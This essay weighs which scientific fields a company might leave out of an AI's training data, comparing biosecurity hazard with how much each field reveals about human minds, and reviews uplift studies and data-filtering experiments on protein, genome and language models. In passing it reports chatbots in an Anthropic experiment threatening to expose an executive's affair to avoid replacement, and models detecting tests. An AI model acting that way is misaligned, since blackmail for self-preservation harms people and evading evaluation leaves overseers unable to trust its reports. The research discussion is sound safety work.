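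Researchers run uplift studies to find out whether such answers help anyone in practice, comparing people with an AI model to people with only the internet. Early studies found little benefit. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites an OpenAI evaluation of 100 participants in which GPT-4 improved accuracy at most mildly, by an amount too small to distinguish from chance. A RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without a language model. Both studies tested models that are now very old.

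Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial in a real laboratory, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Each person worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless substitute for anything dangerous. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off.

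Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. During the study, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

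This null result is weak because, with nine successes in total, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a slight hindrance and more than a doubling. People with AI also got further through the procedures, reaching 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked at a higher rate than people without it.

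A reanalysis makes the result less reassuring. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong materials. So the novices didn't fail only for lack of practical skill. Models from 2026 give more accurate advice, which removes one of the obstacles. Only a new trial could show whether novices would now succeed more often.

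AI already helps novices a lot with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested two groups of novices on eight sets of biology problems. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds and some programming experience did longer coding tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. This number can't be compared with the 1.4 from the laboratory trial, because it measures correct answers and the 1.4 measures finished physical work. But it fits the view that AI currently helps more with intellectual work than with physical laboratory work.

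Developers have become less willing to rule out serious help. In December 2025, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 under its stricter ASL-3 protections and admitted it wasn't sure how test results translate into real-world uplift. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial that tested whether Beam helped novices more than an existing model, Kimi K3, in planning the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. This comparison makes sense for a release decision, because a model adds little risk if an equally helpful one is already available. But the trial involved no laboratory work, and Beam's developers say the results are not statistically significant.

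All of these tests stop well short of an attack. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews what biosecurity evaluations measure and how far that is from an estimate of real-world risk. Models can also increasingly detect tests, so a low score may understate what they can do.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases of scientists using Claude for biology that the company found concerning enough to block (recounted in Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Five cases are too few to show how common misuse is, but the users were scientists, which fits the experts' greater worry about skilled people.

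### Who protects the biological tools

Besides language models, AI tools made for biology could also help someone make a biological weapon. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, built a Global Risk Index of these tools. It covers eight categories, including protein engineering, viral vector design and the prediction of pathogen properties. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) reports that the team found 1,131 tools and assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail. Of those 57, the team recommended action on 23%, recommended considering action on 26%, and judged that 51% needed no immediate action. More than 60% of the tools in the highest-risk group were open source.

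RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* counts only 13 tools of high concern, so the 60% is about eight tools. Several of the 13 can do things like predict which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Because the team deliberately chose advanced tools, the 23% doesn't apply to all 1,131, where the share is probably much lower.

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* looked at a wider set of 1,196 models released since September 2024. Only 3.2% had any documented safeguards, and only 2.5% had a documented risk assessment. Among the leading language models, 95% had safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the other models. About 58% of all models had open code for running them, and 23% had open weights.

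Some tools, such as a model that predicts the solubility of enzymes, hardly need safeguards, so a low rate of safeguards isn't alarming in itself. But the more dangerous tools are no harder to obtain than the rest, and leaving virology out of the company's own AI would therefore not keep viral design tools away from a determined expert. It might still keep them away from a novice, who wouldn't know how to run them without help.

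That barrier may be weakening too. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that the seven AI agents it tested could carry out the first steps of using such tools. If agents learn to do the rest, a novice may not need to understand the tools.

### Whether knowledge is what stops attackers

Sceptics have a good argument against this worry. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, so many thousands of people have the relevant training, yet almost none has attacked anyone. Batalis asks whether knowledge is the barrier. An attacker also needs equipment, materials and money, and must produce the agent, deliver it and avoid getting caught. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, made a chemical weapon but failed to use it as planned.

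The usual reply is that trained people rarely want to kill, and people who want to kill rarely have training. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that AI will give the skill to people who want to kill. As a hypothetical example, suppose that in a population of a billion, one person in a million wants to cause mass death and, independently, one in a thousand has the skill to do it. Then one person has both. If AI raises the share of people with the skill to one in ten, a hundred people have both.

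But this calculation assumes that skill is all they lack. If only one in a hundred could also get the materials, the expected number falls back to one. This is why several experts who spoke to Transformer would rather fix gaps outside AI, for example by having synthetic DNA companies check their orders.

Researchers disagree about how much a lack of laboratory skill prevents misuse. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) and their colleagues at SecureBio argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. The colleagues have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them. But in the trial by Hong and colleagues, about 94% of novices failed even with a fully equipped laboratory, free materials and unlimited attempts. Those novices had only eight weeks, though, and half of them had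 AI models that often gave them misleading information. A lack of practical skill still seems to stop most beginners, but relying on this for long would probably be unwise.

If the sceptics are right that something other than knowledge stops attackers, every field is less hazardous. The ranking also changes slightly, because if production is the hard part, knowledge that helps people make and grow biological agents is more dangerous than knowledge that helps them design new ones.

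### The ten fields by hazard

We ranked the fields below from most to least hazardous, using our own judgement. We gave most weight to whether a field deals with agents that spread by themselves, then to the scale of harm, and then to how much scarce expertise an AI trained on the field could supply.

1. **Virology.** It studies agents that spread between people, and all four restricted BDL tiers consist of viral data.
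2. **Protein engineering.** Proteins determine much of what a pathogen or toxin does, and an AI that can redesign them could help an expert go beyond what nature offers. Most of the field's work is harmless, but its methods transfer easily.
3. **Bacteriology.** Some bacteria cause severe disease, and research on drug resistance is dual-use. Antibiotics and slower spread usually limit the scale.
4. **Toxicology.** People can turn a model that screens medicines for toxicity towards finding poisons instead, a danger that MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) discusses. But poisons don't spread from person to person.
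5. **Immunology.** Knowing how the body recognises a pathogen helps people design vaccines, and could also help someone get around them. The knowledge is of little use for this without a pathogen to apply it to.
6. **Epidemiology.** It could help an attacker judge how an outbreak would develop, but not make the agent.
7. **Human genomics.** It can reveal why some people are more susceptible to a disease, which is one of the US policy's seven concerns. Getting from there to a weapon would take a great deal of other knowledge.
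8. **Neuroscience.** Some toxins act on nerves, and the field explains how, but most of its work has nothing to do with harmful agents.
9. **Plant physiology.** An attack on crops could cause serious hunger, but this field mostly studies how healthy plants grow.
10. **Psychiatry.** It contains almost nothing about making, changing or spreading a biological agent.

Virology's first place is the most certain part of this ranking, and the bottom four fields are clearly less hazardous than the top four. Second and third place depend on which kind of attacker the company fears. Protein engineering is more useful to an expert who wants something new, while bacteriology may be more useful to someone with modest skills who wants something that already exists. The availability of data favours protein engineering for second place. According to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026),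 high-quality datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures, so an AI is likely to become very good at proteins sooner than at most other things.

Plant physiology's rank depends more than any other field's on where the company draws the field's boundaries. US policy counts damage to agriculture as well as to human health, so a company whose plant data included the viruses and fungi that destroy crops would have to move the field up several places. Boundaries also matter in virology, where a collection limited to viruses that infect bacteria would be in BDL-0 and much less hazardous than the field's rank suggests.

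## How far the two rankings are opposed

The table below shows the company's two rankings side by side. Rank 1 is the lowest and 10 the highest, so protein engineering reveals the least about human minds and virology is the most hazardous. The last column gives the square of the difference between a field's two ranks.

| Field | Psychological entanglement | Biosecurity hazard | Squared difference |
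|---|---|---|---|
| Protein engineering | 1 | 9 | 64 |
| Plant physiology | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Virology | 3 | 10 | 49 |
| Bacteriology | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Immunology | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Toxicology | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Human genomics | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| Epidemiology | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| Neuroscience | 9 | 3 | 36 |
| Psychiatry | 10 | 1 | 81 |

Most fields at the top and bottom of the table rank high on one measure and low on the other. Plant physiology is the obvious exception, and immunology and toxicology rank near the middle on both.

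### Measuring the inversion

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. Identical rankings score 1, exactly reversed rankings score −1, and unrelated rankings score near 0. When no two fields tie, the formula is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a field's two ranks, Σd² is the sum of the squared differences, and n is the number of fields.

The squared differences in rank sum to 266, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 266) / (10 × 99), or about −0.61. The two rankings are fairly strongly opposed, but well short of a complete inversion.

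Plant physiology is the main reason the two rankings are not perfectly opposed. If the company drops it and re-ranks the other nine fields from 1 to 9, the squared differences sum to 234 and ρ = 1 − (6 × 234) / (9 × 80) = −0.95, close to the −1 of a perfect reversal.

Adding fields can weaken the inversion just as easily. Ecology was on the company's original list, and it belongs close to plant physiology on both measures. Adding it as an eleventh field weakens the correlation to about −0.37. Adding industrial enzyme work, which is also near the bottom of both rankings, as a twelfth weakens it to about −0.2. None of these changes requires rating virology or psychiatry differently.

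The correlation also depends on how the company defines each field. If it counted crop diseases as plant physiology, plant physiology might move up to fifth from the bottom on hazard, and the correlation for the ten fields would strengthen to −0.83. The order of fields that are nearly tied matters much less. Swapping protein engineering and bacteriology on hazard gives −0.58, and swapping epidemiology and neuroscience on entanglement gives −0.59.

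How strongly the two rankings are opposed depends mainly on which fields are listed, so a company that wanted a dramatic number could get one by choosing its fields. A test of statistical significance wouldn't help, because these ten fields weren't drawn at random and the ranks are judgements. Ranks also don't show how far apart the fields are. On hazard, virology is one place above protein engineering, which is one place above bacteriology, but the two gaps may be very different in size.

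### Why the pattern exists

The inversion arises because the properties that make a biological agent harmful are largely molecular, and researchers can study molecules without studying minds. Whether a virus can enter a cell depends on how its proteins fit those on the cell's surface, and whether it survives outside the body depends on its chemistry. The data that Bloomfield and colleagues would restrict are mostly measurements like these. People may supply the cells for such experiments, but their beliefs and desires, which are most of the evidence in psychiatry, don't affect the results.

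Studying molecules keeps a field from revealing much about human minds, but the field is hazardous only if those molecules belong to something that can hurt people. The four fields that reveal least about minds are the three most hazardous ones and plant physiology. The company can therefore expect a very hazardous field to reveal little about minds, but it can't assume that a field is hazardous because it reveals little about them.

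### Fields that are low on both measures

Much of plant science has low entanglement and low hazard, since research on photosynthesis or drought helps neither a manipulator nor an attacker. The draft US biosafety policy from NIH (2026) gives this some support, because it counts work with genetically modified cells, viruses and organisms "other than plants" as research involving biohazards if it could put human health at risk. But the draft concerns laboratory safety, so it is weak evidence about weapons. Research on plant diseases is more hazardous, and *BioTIER* includes agricultural pathogens among the risks it tests for.

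Ecology is similar. Soil nutrient measurements and beetle counts are harmless in both respects, but some ecologists study which animal viruses might cross into people, and Bloomfield and colleagues would restrict part of that data. Conservation research also has to predict what farmers and fishers will do, so it would teach an AI something about people.

Industrial enzyme work belongs to protein engineering, which ranks second on hazard. But an enzyme that removes stains at low temperatures is harmless, and designing one does not require an AI to know about human minds. A company that wanted only better enzymes could leave most of the more dangerous proteins out of its training data.

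An AI for crops or enzymes could therefore avoid the conflict almost entirely, which shows that a useful scientific AI need not be dangerous in either way. Such an AI won't satisfy a company that wants to cure diseases.

### Fields that are considerable on both

Epidemiology ranks eighth on entanglement and fifth on hazard, and the two ranks reflect different parts of the field. The entanglement comes mainly from forecasting how people will behave in an outbreak, which is little help in making a pathogen. Epidemiologists also measure how fast particular variants of a virus spread, which reveals very little about human minds. Bloomfield and colleagues put transmission rates linked to viral variants in BDL-3, their second most restricted tier.

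In the pharmacology of drugs that act on the brain, chemistry is harder to separate from knowledge of the mind. A researcher who tests a sedative needs to know both its chemistry and how it affects awareness, mood and judgement. This field isn't among the ten, but it would probably rank just below neuroscience on entanglement and just below toxicology on hazard. Including it would change the correlation only slightly, from −0.61 to −0.57.

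Its hazard comes from incapacitating agents, chemicals meant to disable people without killing them. *Central Nervous System-Acting Chemical Agent (CNSAC) Weapons* (Crowley and Dando, 2024) describes how Russian special forces used one in October 2002, when armed Chechen separatists held about 900 hostages in a Moscow theatre. The chemical, apparently related to an anaesthetic, sedated the people inside, and the soldiers shot all the separatists. The chemical also killed more than 120 hostages.

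Supporters of such weapons want a way to end a siege quickly without a massacre, and some would also use them in battles where fighters and civilians are mixed together. Critics reply that nobody can control the dose. A crowd includes children, old people and people with weak hearts, and an aerosol does not spread evenly through a building. The Royal Society's *Brain Waves Module 3* (2012) identified research on anaesthetics and brain-acting drugs, combined with better drug delivery, as a possible route to these weapons, but concluded that an absolutely safe one is not technically feasible. Scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) thought it unlikely that anyone would find a compound with a sufficient safety margin, though in 2008 they acknowledged that new compounds might come closer.

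The legal dispute is about policing. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans these chemicals as weapons in armed conflict but allows toxic chemicals for law enforcement if their types and quantities suit that purpose. The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) states that spraying brain-acting chemicals does not count as law enforcement under the convention. Member states adopted it by 85 votes to 10. China, Iran and Russia voted against it and, with Syria, declared that it exceeded the conference's powers and had no legal effect.

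Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, also complained that the decision does not specify which chemicals it covers. TASS quotes him as saying that about 10,000 such substances have uses in agriculture, medicine and elsewhere. Crowley and Dando support the decision but agree that it needs to define the chemicals it covers. They note that it applies only to aerosols and only to chemicals that act on the central nervous system, so they expect the law on other weapons of this kind to remain contested.

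This dispute makes misuse harder for the company to define. Hardly anyone would defend releasing a dangerous virus, but some governments may regard a sedative weapon as a legitimate police tool, so a developer that restricts the relevant pharmacology takes a side. The science is also unusually dual-use. An AI that could predict how different people respond to a sedative would make anaesthesia safer, but it would also weaken one of the critics' best technical arguments against sedative weapons. It would not solve the problem of an aerosol spreading unevenly.

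Crowley and Dando returned to the subject in a 2025 book, which CBW Magazine (2026) describes as a proposal for broader arms control. Asianet Newsable's report on their work warns that knowledge used to treat anxiety or epilepsy could also let people manipulate emotions and impair judgement with great precision. The claim of precision is the least convincing part, given what happened in Moscow. Even so, a crude weapon can kill many people, so this field deserves a higher hazard rank than neuroscience as a whole.

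### Dividing the fields by data type

Most of the fields, including epidemiology and protein engineering, contain material that ranges widely in risk, so the company could sort kinds of data instead of whole fields. These ratings, like the ranks above, are rough judgements.

| Kind of data | Psychological entanglement | Biosecurity hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Plant growth and industrial enzymes | Low | Low |
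| Recordings from single nerve cells | Low | Low |
| Records of therapy sessions | High | Low |
| Surveys of whom people meet and whether they follow health advice | High | Low |
| Effects of sedatives on awareness and mood | Considerable | Considerable |
| Measurements of what makes human viruses spread or cause disease | Low | High |

Sorting this way removes much of the conflict. The company could keep the parts of neuroscience that deal with nerve cells and leave out those that deal with persuasion and choice. It could also keep research on viruses that infect only bacteria without collecting measurements of what makes a human virus more dangerous. The conflict remains for a small amount of data that reveals little about minds but is very hazardous.

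The core is small even within microbiology, since the unrestricted tier, BDL-0, includes all bacterial data. Pannu, one of the tiers' designers, guesses in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, that BDL-0 would hold about 99% of all biological data, but adds that there are no real numbers to base this on because nobody comprehensively tracks such datasets. Axios reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the general approach of protecting a narrow band of data and leaving the rest open.

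The tiers probably make the core look a little too small, since they leave out dangerous bacteria and toxins. *BioTIER* includes these and still concludes that only a tiny fraction of biological knowledge could contribute to a catastrophe. It sorts biology by topic into three sets, none of which corresponds to a university department: a narrow set that could enable catastrophic harm, dual-use biomedical research, and a broad set of related biology that models should always discuss.

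A finer division is useful only if Bloomfield and colleagues are right that a model's abilities depend closely on the particular data it is trained on. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They used ESM-2, a type of model that learns to fill in hidden parts of protein sequences, and trained versions of it on a standard protein database after removing different sets of viral proteins.

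Proteins from viruses that infect humans made up 0.11% of the database's entries, while all viral proteins and their close relatives made up 4.8%. In a model with 650 million parameters, removing the smaller set increased the prediction error on viral proteins by 0.102 nats, and removing the larger set increased it by 0.161. Removing the smaller set thus had nearly two-thirds of the effect, though it took out only about one forty-second as much data. When the researchers removed only some viruses, performance fell mainly on the families they had removed and hardly changed on non-viral proteins.

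This is good evidence for dividing by data type, but the effect was uneven. In the largest model, with three billion parameters, one family of viruses accounted for about 77% of the increase in error across the families with enough test sequences to compare. The researchers also trained each model only once, and they measured how well it predicts viral proteins, not how much it would help an attacker.

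Permitted data can also teach a model part of what the company left out. Maiwald and colleagues took a model trained without viral proteins and trained it further on measurements of how mutations affect non-viral ones. This restored 63% of its lost ability to predict the effects of mutations in viral proteins, or 33% on a separate set of tests. Mutations apparently have some of the same effects on viral and non-viral proteins.

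Pannu also worries that if building an AI that designs viruses to attack bacteria becomes easy, applying the same method to viruses that attack people may become easy too. The ESM-2 results suggest that a model won't carry over well to human viruses without the relevant data, but someone who has that data could train another model.

The core is small, but losing it could still hold back important research. Pannu explains that researchers could design COVID-19 vaccines so quickly because they already knew which protein to target from years of work on an earlier, related virus. A company that wants to help with the next pandemic may need the kind of data it has most reason to leave out. Dividing by data type spares plant scientists and most neuroscientists a problem that isn't theirs, but it helps vaccine developers much less.

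### Manipulation as a second kind of misuse

Psychiatry has the lowest hazard rank only because the ranking is about biological weapons. People could also misuse knowledge of minds to sell things, win elections or exploit lonely people.

Skladany, a law professor, proposes in *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, an essay in the magazine Noema, that lawmakers ban research in behavioural economics and neuroscience from AI training data. The ban would cover findings such as loss aversion (people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain) and framing effects (the wording of a choice changes what people choose). It would also cover research on how rewards, punishments and time pressure affect decisions. Skladany calls such limits "datarails", by analogy with the guardrails that restrict a model's answers.

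The case for datarails is that guardrails keep failing because users find new ways around them. A developer can't anticipate every trick, but it can inspect its training data before training starts. Manipulation is also hard to catch in a model's answers. A filter can easily recognise a request for bomb-making instructions, but a chatbot that nudges someone towards a political view over several months may never write a sentence that the filter would stop.

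The essay's opening example weakens the case for its proposal. In an Anthropic experiment, chatbots with access to an executive's emails discovered that the company planned to replace them, and they often threatened to reveal the executive's affair. A model can make that threat without knowing behavioural economics, as long as it knows that people want to keep affairs secret, which it could learn from almost any novel. Skladany concedes that AI might discover human weaknesses from the way people communicate, but treats this as a future possibility. General language models seem to have learned about people this way already.

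The essay also doesn't compare a model that has read behavioural economics with one that hasn't, so it is hard to say how much the ban would achieve. Banning neuroscience seems particularly crude, because most research on nerve cells wouldn't help a model persuade anybody. Skladany would allow exceptions for specialised medical and educational tools that are isolated from the internet and from other AI programs. The company's scientific AI might well qualify for one.

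The proposal makes more sense for an AI that is not trained on novels or chat logs. If the company trains its model only on selected scientific papers and measurements, behavioural research could be the model's main source of knowledge about how to influence people. Leaving that research out would then remove much of the model's knowledge of people, which would help protect against both deception by the AI and manipulation by its operator.

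Counting manipulation as misuse greatly changes the comparison between fields. As a rough illustration, suppose a field has the same rank for usefulness in manipulation as for psychological entanglement, and the company adds this rank to the one for biosecurity hazard. Nine of the ten fields then score between 10 and 13, and plant physiology scores 4. Psychiatry scores 11, one point more than protein engineering. This sum gives equal weight to manipulation and biological weapons, which many people would reject because an engineered pandemic could kill millions in a few months. But if manipulation gets any substantial weight, psychiatry no longer looks like the safe choice for a developer who fears misuse.

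People who fear misalignment and people who fear misuse would then both have a reason to withhold the sciences of the mind, but they would still disagree about the most dangerous part of virology. Data exclusion also works better for that part of virology. Detailed measurements of dangerous viruses are expensive, and Pannu thinks that perhaps a few dozen laboratories or fewer produce the most sensitive kinds. Knowledge of how to flatter or frighten someone is harder to exclude because it is in most of what people have written.

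## Leaving fields out of the training data

To exclude a field from the training data, a developer defines the unwanted material, finds and removes it, and trains a model on the rest. The developer then tests whether the model lacks the unwanted ability and whether it has lost any others. The most informative tests compare it with a second model that has the same design and the same amount of training, but on the full data. Without this comparison, the developer can't tell whether the model is bad at virology because of the missing data or would have been bad at it anyway.

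### Finding the material to remove

Public protein databases record which organism each sequence came from, so a developer who wants to drop viral proteins can mostly look them up. Web pages have no such labels, so removing text about dangerous biology requires a classifier, a program that guesses which documents contain it.

Even a good classifier can remove more harmless documents than dangerous ones when the dangerous ones are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 documents in a million are dangerous, and that the classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It removes 9,500 dangerous documents and 49,500 harmless ones, and misses 500 dangerous ones. Many of the harmless documents it removes will be ordinary biology, because they most resemble the dangerous ones.

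O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a two-stage filter to limit this damage. A language model first compiled a list of terms that suggest hazardous content, drawn from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. About 92% of the web documents contained too few of these terms to need a second look. A classifier trained on expert-labelled examples then judged the rest. In the last phase of training, which included more science, the list alone removed 9.36% of documents. Adding the classifier cut this to 4.96%, clearing nearly half of the documents the list had flagged. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation used for training.

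*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared six ways of spotting text that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The most accurate was a large language model given written instructions, which scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 means catching every harmful document and flagging no harmless ones. But when the researchers used a classifier of this kind to check the documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained on unfiltered data.

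Chen and colleagues suspect that their AI-written test documents were too unlike real web pages. Whatever the cause, a developer who wants to judge a filter has to train a model on the filtered data and test what the model learned, because the filter's accuracy on examples isn't enough. This is expensive if the model is large.

### What protein and genome models lost

ESM3 is a family of models that predict and design proteins. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes and Rives, 2025) describes how its developer, EvolutionaryScale, prepared a 1.4-billion-parameter version for public release. The company removed 10.6 million sequences from the training data that resembled viral proteins or proteins from a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* reports 2.78 billion natural proteins in the training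 data, so the filter removed roughly 0.4%. Users can prompt ESM3 with keywords that describe what a protein does, and the company also deleted 14% of these because of their links to viruses or toxins.

The developers then tested how well the model predicted the effects of mutations, using Spearman's correlation to compare its ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements. For viral proteins, the correlation was 0.28 for an otherwise identical unfiltered model and 0.17 for the filtered one. For other proteins, it was almost the same, at 0.46 and 0.45. A simple table of how often one amino acid replaces another in nature also scores about 0.17 on the viral proteins, although it contains no information about any particular protein family.

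The filter had much less effect on the model's ability to predict the shapes of viral proteins. The twin scored 0.60 on a scale that runs to 1, and the filtered model scored 0.56. All proteins fold according to the same physics, so a model can probably learn most of what it needs about folding from proteins that have nothing to do with viruses. Which mutations a virus tolerates depends more on the particular virus. Because the effect of an exclusion varies with the ability being tested, a developer has to name the ability it wants to remove and test for that one.

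Evo 2 is a much larger model, with up to 40 billion parameters, trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, and Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that the model was bad at predicting those genomes. Its predictions about mutations in proteins from human viruses had no correlation with laboratory measurements, but on bacterial and human proteins it was competitive with the best comparable protein models.

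Evo 2's loss looks more complete than ESM3's, but the evidence is weaker because the developers did not train a version of Evo 2 on unfiltered data for comparison. Even the version of ESM3 trained on all the data scored only 0.28 on viral proteins, so some of Evo 2's failure may have nothing to do with the exclusion.

### The effect of scale

The ESM-2 experiments by Maiwald and colleagues showed that removing a few viral families mostly affects those families. They also provide the best evidence on the effect of model size. The researchers trained twin models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and gave every model the same amount of training. They then tested the models on filling in hidden parts of a protein, predicting the effects of mutations, and working out which distant parts of a protein touch once it has folded.

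Filtering hurt the larger models more on viral proteins. On the mutation test, the correlation for these proteins was 0.196 higher in the largest unfiltered model than in the smallest. Without viral data, the same increase in size raised it by only 0.071, or 36% as much (plausible range 13% to 60%). For non-viral proteins, the filtered models improved with size 99% as much as the unfiltered ones.

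Filtering caused no statistically significant loss on the mutation test until models reached 650 million parameters, where it lowered the correlation by 0.068. At 3 billion parameters, it lowered the correlation by 0.124. Small models predict viral mutations poorly even with all the data, so filtering can't lower their scores much. A company that tests its filter on a small, cheap model could therefore wrongly conclude that the filter does nothing.

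The trend is encouraging because larger models are the most likely to be dangerous. The gap in filling in hidden parts of viral proteins was also still widening when training stopped, so the experiment may understate the effect of filtering on a model trained for longer. But even the largest of these models is less than a tenth the size of Evo 2, and the trend may not continue indefinitely.

The largest filtered model's losses on the mutation test varied between viral families, as they had on the test of prediction error. The researchers could be confident of a loss in only one family, and scores for at least two others hardly changed. The family with the largest loss was the one the unfiltered model had predicted best. Scores had less room to fall for families the model had never predicted well, and a better model might predict those well. If the company is worried about particular viruses,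 it needs to test those, because a large average drop could come entirely from other viruses.

No benchmark yet translates a loss on tests like these into a reduction in biological risk, as Maiwald and colleagues point out.

Exclusion is also not permanent, because later training on the withheld material can restore part of an excluded ability, and sometimes nearly all of it. This matters most for a developer that publishes its model's weights, since anyone can then train the model further. A company that keeps the weights private can decide what further training to allow. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that exclusion may need to be combined with controls on who can get the models or the data.

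### What language models lost

A language model learns biology from prose that mixes dangerous facts with harmless ones, so it is less obvious that a filter could separate them. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their strongest filter used only the list of terms and removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. They deliberately removed too much rather than too little.

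The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test covering facts that are related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version that never showed the model the options side by side.

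The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version. On the first, they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but still better than chance, perhaps because some shortcuts remained. The researchers found no overall loss in common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension or the 53 academic subjects they tested outside biology.

That result is good for a general chatbot but less reassuring for a company that builds an AI for the life sciences, because its customers want the knowledge closest to what the filter removes. Chen and colleagues found in their experiments that an overly aggressive filter mainly harmed performance on ordinary chemistry and biology.

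At their preferred setting, Chen and colleagues found no significant drop on any harmless test. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because they count only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, and that margin fell from 8.7 to 5.8 percentage points.

Both descriptions are correct, but even the unfiltered model knew very little. It beat guessing by less than nine points, so it is a poor test of whether filtering would work on a model that could really help somebody make a weapon. The filter is also hard to compare with the one in *Deep Ignorance*, because the researchers describe the model as medium-sized and don't say how much data they removed.

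O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing dangerous facts with false ones, hoping that a misinformed model would be even safer than an ignorant one. They had an AI rewrite papers on hazardous biology to include errors, and added the results to the last phase of training. This didn't help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the biology-like text made the models better at exploiting shortcuts in the test.

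### What a model can look up

Filtering limits what a model learns in training, but the model can still use information from a document in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a relevant research abstract, the models answered questions about it well.

A scientific AI will be much more useful if it can search the literature, but a company that removes virology from the training data and then connects the model to every virology journal loses much of the benefit of removing it. An attacker could search those journals without the AI, so the extra danger comes from having a model that can explain them. Because a model can use material it wasn't trained on, a company that keeps control of its model could train it without the sensitive material and supply that material only to vetted users.

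### Suppressing knowledge during training

A model trained on filtered data can still learn the removed subject elsewhere. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) therefore also trained models to be bad at the unwanted subject. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and first removed the most medical fifth of an educational web dataset. Then, after every fifty ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text.

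The effect lasted much longer than that of filtering alone. In the largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, reversing the loss took about 20 times as much later training. In the smallest, with 113 million parameters, it took only 3 times as much. Suppression may therefore become more effective as models grow, though the researchers used slightly different settings for the largest model. Even 20 times as much training can be a small amount, so suppression can't be relied on to make the loss permanent.

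Suppression was fairly selective, but it did some damage to neighbouring subjects. In the largest model, the researchers' measure of error rose by 4.09 on medical questions, the subject they wanted to remove, compared with 1.27 after filtering alone. On biology questions, the closest subject they wanted to keep, it rose by 0.59, compared with 0.44. If the company suppressed virology this way, the neighbouring subject at risk would be immunology, which it needs for vaccines.

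Glarou and Jaggi tested medicine in small models, so their result is little direct evidence about pathogens in large ones. Medicine is also a far broader subject than dangerous virology. A narrower subject might be easier to suppress without harming related knowledge, or the model might have too few examples to learn what it is supposed to be bad at.

### Text about AI and the conduct of models

All of these experiments concern misuse. The closest evidence on misalignment comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which studied whether models behave worse because they were trained on so much text about AI behaving badly. The web has plenty of science fiction about murderous computers and research papers about deceptive models, and a model acting as an AI assistant may draw on both.

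The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI, along with hostile portrayals of other nonhuman intelligent beings, and this filter flagged 9.3% of the main training data. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus AI-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a high-stakes choice and behaved either badly or well.

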